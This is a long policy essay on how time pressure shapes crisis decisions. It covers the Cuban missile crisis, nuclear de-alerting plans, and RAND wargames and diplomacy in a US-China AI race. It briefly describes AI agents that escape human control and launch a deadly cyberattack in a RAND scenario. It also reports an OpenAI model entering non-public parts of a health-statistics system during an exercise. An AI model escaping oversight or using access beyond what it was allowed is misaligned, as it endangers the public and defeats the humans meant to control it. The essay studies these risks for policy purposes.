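On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Six days later he went on television to announce a naval blockade. He had secretly taped many of the meetings in between, so historians can follow much of the debate without relying on the participants' memories.

The tapes support the usual story that Kennedy began by favouring force. Late on the first morning he told his advisers that they were certainly going to take out the missiles, and the question was whether to bomb other targets too. Robert McNamara insisted that any air strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, because otherwise the Soviets might launch some of them first. McNamara suggested a blockade that evening, but Kennedy still leaned towards a strike.

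Over the next few days some advisers compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and several worried that the Soviet Union would retaliate against West Berlin. The Joint Chiefs were still pressing for an air strike on 19 October. Kennedy chose the blockade the following afternoon, at a meeting in the White House residence that he did not tape, so historians depend on written minutes of the discussion.

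By then, intelligence officials believed that some of the missiles were operational. McNamara's deadline had passed, but like the general's clock in the simulation, it applied to only one option, in this case an air strike, which had become more dangerous. Kennedy could still blockade the island and negotiate.

In a television interview in December 1962, Kennedy said he probably would not have chosen as prudently in the Cuban missile crisis if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. He chose a blockade about 104 hours after his first briefing. If events had moved ten times faster, to use MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea, he would have had to decide by about seven o'clock on the first evening, when he still favoured bombing.

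But one crisis cannot prove that more time makes leaders more cautious. Kennedy's advisers received new information during the week, including photographs of more missile sites and the Air Force's admission that it could not guarantee destroying every missile. They might have changed their minds just as much had they known this on the first day. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, moved toward using force and argued for an air strike late in the week. Even with the extra days, the advisers did not learn that Soviet troops in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons and might have used them against an American invasion.

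Kennedy also had those days partly because his government kept its discovery secret. If the news had leaked on the first afternoon, he would have faced public pressure to respond, and the Soviet Union could have hidden the missiles or threatened to use them.

Extra time also lets a leader consult more people. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, sees little benefit in sole presidential authority when a decision is not urgent, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. He suggests the procedures could require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council in those cases.

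### Exercises about an AI race

The main evidence on AI decisions that might take months comes from exercises run by RAND. Each lasts about two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who usually take the roles of senior officials advising the president. They discuss a crisis, then receive a second briefing in which it usually gets worse. The players have to give their advice the same day, even if the officials in the scenario would have months.

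Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. Players first heard intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted government support.

Every group received the same 12-month figure, so the disagreement about time described earlier came from the players' own ideas about AGI. Players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage, and so wanted to bypass normal procedures, also more seriously considered measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Others worried more about AI safety and were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

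The programme could easily miss its 12-month target. Even if China met it, the five-month response assumed in the earlier examples would have left the United States with seven months to spare, and China would still have had to turn AGI into usable power. Players had good reason to treat the news as urgent, but the timetable did not require them to skip the usual checks unless they also believed that arriving first would settle the contest.

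Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the game Robot Insurgency four times. In its scenario, someone uses a cyberattack to take control of vehicles, robots and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Players had to recommend a response before they knew who was responsible, and they felt pressure because they feared another attack.

The players' advice depended mainly on who or what they suspected. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and the United States should move quickly to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped human control, however, they would need China's help to lock down computer networks. The government could not easily mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it. Players also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards a more aggressive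 response.

In the second half, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. A government that had spent the week preparing to fight China would have antagonised a country whose help it now needed. Waiting for the evidence would have prevented that mistake, though it would also have given any attacker another week. Players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of important infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

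### When the deadline is a belief

People who believe time is running out can feel urgency however much time they actually have. The rule for waiting in the earlier section on use-it-or-lose-it pressure can show how large this effect might be. In the slow case, the penalty was 30 for attacking a rival's project and 100 for losing to the rival. An immediate attack had a 60 per cent chance of success, and a later one 40 per cent.

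Suppose the government is 55 per cent sure that the threat is real. Waiting is then narrowly the best choice. But if a briefing convinces the government that a later attack would have only a 10 per cent chance of success, the best choice is to attack immediately.

| Expected cost to the government | It expects a 40% chance of success later | It expects a 10% chance of success later |
|---|---|---|
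| Attack now | 52 | 52 |
| Wait, and attack if the threat is real | 49.5 | 66 |
| Never attack | 55 | 55 |

The two columns differ only in how quickly the government believes its opportunity is disappearing. The rival's project is the same in both, and so is the government's certainty that the threat is real.

Believing that time is short also makes a mistake harder to discover. Suppose a government would normally spend two months judging a threat and one month preparing a response. If it thinks it has only two months in total, it must halve the time for judgement. That is the only way to act in time if the belief is correct, but if the government really has two years, it gives up a month of checking for nothing and may start a war long before it needed to decide.

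Officials can also overestimate how much time they have. A government convinced that AGI was decades away might follow every normal procedure and still act too late. The danger comes from treating an estimate of the deadline as a fact, especially when the people making the estimate also favour a particular response.

### How much the exercises can predict

Girven, writing for RAND, described the purpose of its exercises as preparedness, not prediction. When Girven wrote, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

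Players in the same session hear and influence one another, so the six sessions of Two Moonshots, which involved 60 or more people, are closer to six independent observations than to 60. RAND also did not assign beliefs at random, so a player who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to expect a lasting first-mover advantage and to favour aggressive action. The exercise therefore cannot establish that the belief about time caused the advice.

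Robot Insurgency had similar weaknesses. Of its 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, many of them junior. RAND made small changes to the scenario between sessions, which helped the discussion but made the groups harder to compare. Players who expect a crisis may also identify one sooner.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) used a larger and more controlled game. It put 580 players in a simulated crisis and varied whether teams had a cyber weakness in their own nuclear command system or a way to attack their opponent's. Fear of a weakness did not create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Teams that were too confident in their cyberattacks posed a greater danger, because they were more willing to target the other side's nuclear forces.

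This is evidence against assuming that a government that feels vulnerable will always rush to strike. It also suggests a follower in an AI race might be more dangerous when sure its sabotage would work than when merely afraid of losing. But the players were in a nuclear crisis and did not have to judge how fast a rival's AI was improving.

An exercise can expose a dangerous assumption even if it can't show how likely an outcome is. Proud Prophet, an American wargame held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), it helped turn US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. A single game could not establish how likely escalation was. Similarly, Two Moonshots can't establish how often officials would bypass normal procedures in an AI race, but it found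 that some people were willing to recommend doing so when they disagreed about how much time they had.

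## De-alerting: proposals to slow nuclear launch

De-alerting means making physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch nuclear weapons. Its supporters mainly want to prevent a launch on a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980. It helps in a roundabout way, because a slower launch actually shortens the president's decision window. If crews needed two extra hours to get a missile ready, the earlier example with radar confirmation would become:

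*30 − 3.5 − 11.5 − 0.5 − 125 = −110.5 minutes*

The president could not launch a de-alerted missile on warning, so there would be no deadline. Everyone would know whether a reported attack was real long before the missile was ready to launch. The disadvantage is that a real attack might destroy the missile in its silo.

### How to slow a launch

*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) set out the best-known plan. The easiest step for a silo missile is to pin open the switch that lets its engine ignite. A maintenance crew then has to enter the silo and remove the pin before anyone can fire the missile remotely. If 50 crews had to visit 500 silos and each visit took two hours, including travel, the first 50 missiles would be ready after two hours and the last 50 after twenty.

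Other changes take more work to undo. Technicians could remove the battery that powers a missile's guidance system in flight, or replace its nose cone with a flat cover that shelters the warheads but prevents the missile from flying. They could also disable the mechanism that opens a Russian silo's lid, so that opening it would require a large crane. Removing the warheads would take weeks to reverse. Satellites could monitor the work and inspectors could confirm it, but Russian experts objected that their country had too little space to store so many warheads.

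Submarines are harder to de-alert because nobody can easily check them at sea. In 1997 about half of the American missile submarines at sea were travelling to their launch stations on "modified alert", meaning their crews needed about 18 hours to prepare for launch. Blair and colleagues wanted all of them to need at least 24 hours. American crews could also remove the missiles' guidance systems and store them on board, but Russian crews could not reach their missiles from inside the submarine.

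They also wanted most American submarines to stay out of range of Russian targets. A submarine that had to travel 1,500 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour would take 50 hours to get into position. Unlike the other measures, greater distance can lengthen the other side's decision window. If the extra distance added ten minutes to the fifteen-minute flight in the earlier example, a leader with two minutes to decide would have twelve minutes instead.

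A government could also drop launch on warning from its war plans. Phillips, in *No Launch on Warning*, argues that this would be quick and could reduce the risk of a purely accidental nuclear war almost to zero. That estimate is probably too optimistic if the missiles remain ready, because a frightened president could reverse the policy in minutes. But officers would no longer rehearse such a launch or expect the president to consider one.

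| Measure | What must happen before launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Removing target data | Someone reloads the coordinates | Seconds |
| Dropping launch on warning from war plans | The president overrides the policy | No physical delay |
| Disabling mobile launchers | Crews restore the launchers | At least a few hours |
| Pinning ignition switches | Crews visit every silo | 2 to 20 hours in the example |
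| Keeping submarines on modified alert | Crews prepare the missiles | About 18 hours |
| Keeping submarines out of range | Submarines travel to their stations | 50 hours in the example |
| Storing warheads separately | Crews put them back on the missiles | Weeks |

### From the 1991 stand-downs to later campaigns

The largest de-alerting took only a few days and happened without a new treaty. At the end of September 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush ordered American strategic bombers to stand down from the alert they had kept for decades. General Lee Butler, who then led the strategic forces, had advised the move. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert.

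The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded a week later by ordering his forces to deactivate more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. He also promised to keep his bombers at low readiness and his rail-based missiles in their garrisons. Both countries then moved thousands of shorter-range warheads into central storage.

The American military gave up relatively little through Bush's choices. The Minuteman II and Poseidon missiles were due to be eliminated under the START I arms treaty anyway, and the bombers could return to alert in a crisis. The newer land-based missiles remained ready to launch.

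In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. This added almost no time to a launch, since commanders could reload the targets within seconds. According to Blair and colleagues, a Russian missile launched by accident without a programmed target would automatically revert to its main wartime target. American missiles are now aimed at the open ocean by default, which should make an accidental launch less deadly. Ocean targeting would not help if a president ordered a launch on a false alarm, because the order would include real targets.

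The 1997 plan went much further, with the United States acting first. It would pin about 500 Minuteman III missiles, store the warheads of its 50 largest silo missiles and make its submarines slower to fire. Russia could then immobilise many of its own silo missiles and make its submarines and mobile launchers slower to fire. The plan deliberately started with the American weapons that most threatened Russia's ability to retaliate. At the time, Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, and its General Staff apparently feared that only tens of missiles would survive an American attack. Blair and colleagues thought most of the work would take a year or two.

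It did not happen, but the idea gained support at meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits its nuclear-armed members to pursue disarmament. A United Nations conference paper lists de-alerting among the steps agreed in 2000 and in the action plan of 2010. A plan from the campaign group Global Zero, described in MPR News' *Panel calls for steep cuts in US nukes* (2012), would have required 24 to 72 hours of preparation before a submarine or bomber could fire a nuclear weapon.

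In 2015 a Global Zero commission led by General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called on the United States and Russia to drop launch on warning immediately. It proposed that each country take 20 per cent of its nuclear forces off high alert within a year and all of them within ten years. More than 75 former officials, commanders and experts backed the proposal. Two years later, both countries still had about 900 weapons ready to launch within minutes, according to Wright (2017), in *We’ve Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too*.

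The National Security Archive suggests that George W. Bush and Barack Obama may have kept the posture to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon. But official reviews also gave Obama arguments against changing it. A bipartisan commission rejected de-alerting in 2009 and recommended giving the American and Russian presidents more time and information instead. The Pentagon warned in its 2010 nuclear review that an enemy might attack before missiles taken off alert could be made ready again.

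### The study Congress ordered

In 2018 the House of Representatives wanted a study of the benefits and risks of relying less on launch under attack. After negotiations with the Senate, Congress asked more broadly how to increase the time a president has for any nuclear decision. Chambers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses interviewed 33 experts, held a workshop and tested their ideas in two tabletop exercises.

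Their 2019 report identifies four ways to relieve the pressure. The government could give the president more time, help the president use the available time better, reduce the apparent need to decide quickly, or remove the option of a quick launch. The report recommends parts of the first three and rejects the fourth.

Even perfect missile sensors would add only seconds or minutes of decision time, because the missile's flight time would not change. The extra time would matter most if the missile were heading for the president, who might use it to escape.

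IDA saw more promise in spotting preparations for an attack before a launch, for example from unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. During the Cold War, American watch teams studied the normal behaviour of Soviet forces so they would notice changes, but this work later declined. Analysts might read too much into an exercise, though IDA considered the risk manageable because their reports would prompt planning rather than a launch. IDA also wanted agencies to agree in advance on what information a president would need after a limited nuclear strike, when there might be hours or days to respond.

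The cheapest improvements would help the president use the available time better. IDA proposed a crisis handbook covering each nuclear-armed adversary, including how that country might use its weapons and what decisions could arise. The president's senior advisers would practise at least once a year. If the president could not attend, a former politician or close confidant could stand in, so that officers learned to explain military options to a non-specialist. Officials had already made the scripts for emergency calls more conversational.

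IDA acknowledged that busy officials might skip the exercises, and that a leaked account of a poor performance could embarrass them or weaken deterrence. Practice could still prevent some delays, such as an adviser having to learn the procedure during an attack, but it would not show a president whether an alarm was real.

The third approach is to reduce what the United States would lose by waiting to launch. It could prepare to send more submarines to sea in a crisis, protect its bombers better, and make sure the president could still communicate with the forces after an attack. The Obama administration considered mobile land-based missiles for this purpose but chose to replace the Minuteman with another silo missile. IDA recommended designing the new missile so that a mobile version remained possible. It also suggested more conventional weapons that could hit urgent targets, though an adversary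 might respond by building more nuclear weapons.

Removing the option to launch on warning could mean a secret change of policy, a public promise or a physical change to the missiles. IDA concluded that any of these would create "inordinate risk" under current conditions, although they might become more realistic if international relations improved. It argued that they would weaken deterrence and that crews taken off alert would lose some of their skill.

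IDA said it would reconsider if the danger of an accidental nuclear war had grown or the world had become safer, but it thought neither had happened since 2010. Its view that the danger had not grown is open to doubt, because Blair had reported in 2018 that presidents were receiving more warnings about ambiguous threats. IDA also relied heavily on people who had worked in the nuclear system, and it recommended that later research include more former political leaders.

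### The race to re-alert

The main objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two countries have taken all their missiles off alert, and one can restore them in 12 hours while the other needs 24. If both start at the same time, the faster country will have 12 hours when only its missiles are ready, and it might attack during that time. Knowing this, the slower country would have a reason to start re-alerting at the first sign of trouble, which could frighten the faster one into doing the same.

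*De-alerting Strategic Forces*, a chapter in a Hoover Press book, replies that current forces are already prone to a frantic race, since in a crisis both countries might send submarines to sea and disperse bombers or mobile missiles. IDA itself recommends practising some of these moves. The objection therefore applies partly to current forces too, but a large gap in re-alerting times would give a government another reason to hurry.

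Survivable forces reduce the value of winning a race to re-alert. Under the 1997 plan, the United States would have kept six submarines hidden at sea, each with 24 missiles carrying four warheads, for a total of 576 warheads. The submarines would have needed a day to prepare for launch, but any that survived an attack could have done so afterwards. A country that destroyed every American silo missile during the race could still expect devastating retaliation.

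IDA's own analysis supports this reply. IDA judged that Russia could not destroy most of the American force without getting dramatically better at finding submarines. De-alerted missiles would also remain in hundreds of silos, so an attacker would still have to use hundreds of warheads against them. The race would be more dangerous for a country whose submarines rarely left port, such as Russia in the 1990s.

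In an article published by the Future of Life Institute, critics of high alert suggest avoiding the race to re-alert missiles by giving up launch on warning. If a government never intends to launch its silo missiles before they are hit, it has little reason to re-alert them in a crisis. The argument is consistent, but the government would have to stick to its policy when its generals were most worried about losing the missiles.

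Both countries could also proceed in stages, beginning with measures that take the same time to reverse and moving to ones that take longer to reverse once they were confident the arrangement worked. Global Zero's ten-year schedule would have allowed time for this. But the early stages might do little to prevent an accident, because one country could still launch hundreds of missiles by mistake.

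Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, tested a common version of this plan in which each side keeps about 500 warheads on alert. He found that fewer Russian missiles would survive a first strike under this plan than with the forces of 2005. He assumed that Russia would keep its usual mix of weapons, since its military had resisted changes such as moving more warheads to submarines. His result therefore counts more against badly designed reductions than against staged de-alerting in general, but it shows that a smaller alert force can leave a country just as inclined to launch on warning.

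### Whether the other side needs to know

Many de-alerting plans require inspections, so that neither country can secretly prepare an attack. Blair and colleagues proposed using satellites, the inspections allowed by START I, and electronic seals that would reveal whether someone had put a removed part back. Monitoring can reassure a rival, but it also lets the rival see when the missiles are least ready. If inspectors notice crews re-alerting the missiles, the discovery may set off the race to re-alert that critics fear.

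Podvig proposes taking missiles off alert without telling anyone which ones are ready. A missile that cannot launch will not start an accidental war, even if no foreign inspector has checked it. Each country would keep its entire force off alert most of the time but regularly return it to alert in secret. An attacker could never be sure that the missiles were unready, so it would have to assume they could fire.

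If the missiles were ready on only one day in ten, chosen at random, and false alarms were equally likely on any day, a false alarm would be 90 per cent less likely to occur while the missiles were ready. The benefit would be smaller if governments put their missiles back on alert during crises, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

This plan avoids years of negotiations over inspections, but it depends on secrecy. Arms Control Wonk (2005), commenting on an early version, doubted that countries could hide such activity without becoming much less open with each other. If a rival detected it, the crisis could deepen. Podvig also acknowledged that engineers might have to invent new methods, since pulling pins in hundreds of silos or moving warheads by truck would be hard to hide. His proposal is strongest as a way for a country to reduce its own risk of launching by mistake, but it does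 little to reassure the other side.

Podvig and IDA disagree more directly about warning systems. IDA suggested helping Russia improve its system to reduce false alarms. Podvig thought this could be dangerous because Russian officers would trust the improved system more, perhaps more than it deserved. Stanislav Petrov's distrust of a new satellite system in 1983 supports Podvig's view. But American officers rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly because their working sensors showed no attack. Better equipment helps if it gives officers an independent way to check an alarm, rather than just more confidence in the system.

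### Whether deterrence would suffer

IDA's strongest argument for keeping the ability to launch quickly is that it makes attacking the silo missiles riskier, much as Harold Brown argued in the 1970s. American and Russian generals quoted by Common Dreams (2015) replied that both countries had forces designed to survive a first strike. They thought the threat of retaliation afterwards was enough to deter such a strike, and that the danger of launch on warning far exceeded its value.

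The ability to launch quickly may add to deterrence, but only a little if the submarines are safe. This benefit has to be weighed against the risk of accidental launch. IDA called a disarming attack on the United States the least likely of the situations it examined, and the risk of accidental launch is also very small. Neither side has a reliable estimate of either probability. The argument for de-alerting is strongest for silo missiles, because the submarines would still be available for a limited response within hours. A 72-hour delay for every weapon would be harder to defend.

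The loss of crew skill seems a less serious objection. American bombers have been off daily alert since 1991, and IDA still counted on returning them to alert in a crisis. Silo crews could practise with their missiles disabled, though they would probably need more exercises to replace the routine of daily alert.

### Why most missiles stayed on alert

Governments mostly adopted measures that required little sacrifice or were easy to reverse. The 1991 stand-downs were more substantial, but they affected bombers and missiles that both governments were willing to spare. Retargeting took seconds to undo. The United States also reduced its silo missiles to one warhead each, which made each silo a less valuable target but did not slow the missiles' launch.

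Plans to slow the remaining silo missiles failed largely because they would have required the armed forces to change their daily operations. Podvig writes that both militaries were reluctant to do this, and that the demand for verification complicated the plans. In 1998 the two governments made a less demanding agreement, to set up a centre in Moscow to share missile-warning data, but they had still not put it into practice when he wrote.

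Conditions for an inspected agreement had worsened by 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired, as Woolf (2026) discusses in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*. Its inspections could have been a starting point for checking de-alerted missiles. China was also preparing to launch more of its missiles on warning, and an agreement between only the United States and Russia would not cover them.

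American policy in 2026 was closer to IDA's advice than to Global Zero's. The United States was modernising its nuclear command and communications, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how warning systems process, check and present information. *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby said the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options.

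The Pentagon's plan to put less emphasis on damage limitation could eventually make de-alerting easier, but it had already met resistance in Congress. The Arms Control Association quotes a senior congressional staffer who considered the plan badly out of line with President Trump's promise to strengthen the nuclear deterrent.

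## Ways to lengthen the decision window in an AI race

A government that wants more time to decide in an AI race can try to notice a rival's progress sooner, respond faster, make the rival's lead harder to use, or slow the AI itself. The IDA study grouped its ideas for the president in a similar way, but there was no way to slow an incoming missile.

The table applies one change at a time to the two earlier cases, in which the follower needs five months to respond.

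| Change | Slack in the fast case | Slack in the slow case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 31 months |
| Noticing takes two weeks instead of two months | 2.5 months | 32.5 months |
| Judging takes one month instead of two | 2 months | 32 months |
| Better defences add six months to the leader's conversion | 7 months | 37 months |
| AI improves at half the speed | 5 months | 43 months |

The sizes of the changes are only examples, so the table cannot show which measure is best. But faster noticing and judging can add at most the four months those steps take now, while slowing the leader has no such limit. In the fast case, halving the speed of AI multiplies the slack by five, because the follower's government still works at its old pace.

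### Earlier warning

The think tank CNAS wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and measure the performance of leading systems against set thresholds. Analysts could use inputs such as chips to decide which projects to watch, and start to worry when a system reaches a threshold.

Governments can learn more about domestic companies than foreign ones. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking and the selection of "trusted partners". A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that there are no established criteria for being a trusted partner. It suggests that NIST, the US standards agency, publish the criteria, and that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards for evaluating advanced AI.

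An assessor who tested each model when its developer's own staff began using it would have seen Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the public announcement. This would not benefit China directly, but the US government cannot credibly tell China that no American company has automated its research unless it knows this itself.

China would probably want to check for itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how inspectors could monitor large training projects. The researchers designed the system to enforce a halt, but it could provide warning without one.

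Countries would first locate existing AI chips, using supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, so they could tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of this monitoring.

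Checking only for training would reveal a large training run but could miss an intelligence explosion that had already begun. AI systems that do research are mostly running, as a chatbot does, rather than being trained, so an inspector might see nothing unusual. Scher and colleagues accept that once such systems exist, inspectors would also have to control how people use them, which would be more invasive. This is one reason they want to stop before then.

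Inspections could also help a saboteur, because an inspector who knows where the chips are, how they get their power and when a training run will finish knows where and when to attack. In the volume from Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are so entwined that inspectors could not check one without seeing secrets about the other.

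Inspections would arguably add little to a list of bombing targets, because the largest data centres are already easy to find. But inspectors could learn details useful for a cyberattack that satellites cannot photograph. Devices that reported only whether a chip was training a model would reveal much less than foreign engineers on site would, but both governments would have to trust the devices.

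Vaynman and Volpe would avoid much of the intrusion by having leading states and companies form a "cartel". Its members would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. This could prevent some misunderstandings about weapons, but it would help less with a general-purpose system that did AI research in a civilian laboratory and could later design weapons.

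### Deciding in advance

Contingency plans reduce the time officials need to judge a situation and act. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse deciding whether, when and how to stop a Chinese AGI project. They could then debate the grounds for an intervention before they believed they had only weeks left. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players had that debate in the middle of the crisis.

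Preparation that lets a government attack sooner also lets it make a mistake sooner. If the plan lists only kinds of sabotage, officials may overlook the option of waiting, as many people did in Sharon Weiner's survey about nuclear strikes. A better plan would include offers to negotiate and describe the evidence that would count against an attack.

CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. This would give officials an option after the deadline has passed. A government that expects to copy its rival's AI within a few months has less reason to bomb it, provided the rival cannot make its lead permanent in the meantime.

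### US-China talks since May 2026

Talking to the rival could also shorten the time needed for judgment. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. CNA reported in *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in their talks before the next summit.

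At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a Chinese state news report, said the next round of the dialogue would be in November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the subject of the dialogue "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of all kinds, while China kept "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

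In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

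Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no separate session of the dialogue. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Six months of diplomacy had produced a forum, an alert channel and a promise about military decisions. The promise would help prevent a machine from starting a war before a person had considered the evidence, but it would not give that person more time to do so.

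The alert channel could be more useful if it worked. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whom the article cites, warned that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In one such accident described in the article, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics system during an internal exercise in June 2026. If a model had done the same to a Chinese government network during a crisis, a prompt call from Washington might have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding.

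The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise could have used such a channel when they suspected China of an attack that uncontrolled AI had carried out. They would still have had to decide whether to believe a Chinese denial. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, which might build some of the necessary trust.

However, steady progress towards superintelligence is not an incident, and a country that was pulling ahead would have little reason to report it. The two governments were also still competing openly. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Such controls may give the United States more time to respond to Chinese AI, but they give China less time to respond to American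 AI because they make it slower for China to catch up without slowing American progress.

### Riding out the race

A government that could survive losing the race would have less reason to attack before a deadline, which is the idea behind the AGI Rideout strategy. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or limit its pace. An anonymous blog review, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), describes two new bodies in the plan: a Strategic AI Response Agency and an intelligence centre that would watch for destabilising military uses of AI.

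In Frelinger and Mueller's plan, protected data centres serve much the same purpose as missile submarines. The countermeasures address the later hurdles Albert Wohlstetter described for a retaliatory force, which is useless if it survives an attack but can no longer get past the enemy's defences.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM's threat of sabotage reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate rather than on a constant threat to strike first. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would promise not to attack China's AI programme, improve its intelligence about AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and make its whole society harder to damage.

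The last part matters most to him. The United States would disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, defend them, and keep spares. It would also strengthen its cyber defences and practise running essential services with some of their systems down. As with a ride-out nuclear posture, an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation.

Under the waiting rule, protecting the leader's project could discourage an attack. In the fast case, a follower with a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project needed to be only about 17 per cent sure of the threat to justify attacking immediately. If protection halved the chance of success to 30 per cent, that threshold would rise to 33 per cent. If protection cut the chance to 10 per cent, the follower would gain nothing by attacking, even if it was certain of the threat.

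But unlike a submarine, a protected AI project can go on becoming more powerful after surviving an attack. A follower might therefore see protection as preparation for a bid for dominance, and according to the anonymous review, Beijing could interpret it this way. Karl Mueller's chapter for Perry World House and RAND considers reassurance as well as protection, for example through transparency or sharing technology. Protection and reassurance can conflict, since a government cannot easily hide its data centres and also open them to inspectors.

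### If the lead outruns the defences

The anonymous review's main objection is that a self-improving AI might advance too fast for any defender to adapt, so riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. Scher and colleagues have a similar worry about defensive technology in general. Some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be much cheaper than defending against them. Others may succeed for a while because AI becomes able to carry them out before anyone has fixed the weaknesses they exploit.

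James Fearon offers a partial reply, arguing that countermeasures could preserve a nuclear deterrent. A country that used decoys, moved its forces unpredictably and kept several ways of delivering a warhead would not have to match its rival in every field. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, which would also help, though he accepts that a single profound threshold could change his conclusion.

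These replies are fairly convincing about invasion but weaker about an engineered disease or an AI system that escapes human control, because a threat of nuclear retaliation would not stop either. They also depend on resilience that would mostly have to be in place beforehand, since a government cannot build much of it during a four-month takeoff.

The review argues that dispersing data centres and keeping spare capacity would take money and engineers away from innovation. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy. That view makes sense if a country expects accidents and attacks, since a laboratory that has to shut down for months also falls behind.

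### Promises from a future winner

The promise not to attack in Mazarr's plan faces the commitment problem described earlier, so the rest of the plan is meant to make the United States and China rely less on promises. If they stay roughly level, neither gains a big enough lead to ignore the other. If both are resilient, each can survive a broken promise long enough to respond.

A large American investment meant to avoid falling behind could look to China like an attempt to get ahead, and China would have good reason to respond in kind. Mazarr also wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. That restraint would be useful evidence of American intentions, but it would show only how a country behaves while its rival can still punish it. A government could offer stronger reassurance by giving up something it could not quickly regain, such as sole control over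 its chips.

### Slowing the technology itself

The MIRI agreement would lengthen the decision window on the largest scale. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They mainly want to prevent people from losing control of AI, but a halt would also remove the time pressure that frightens rival governments.

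The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit.

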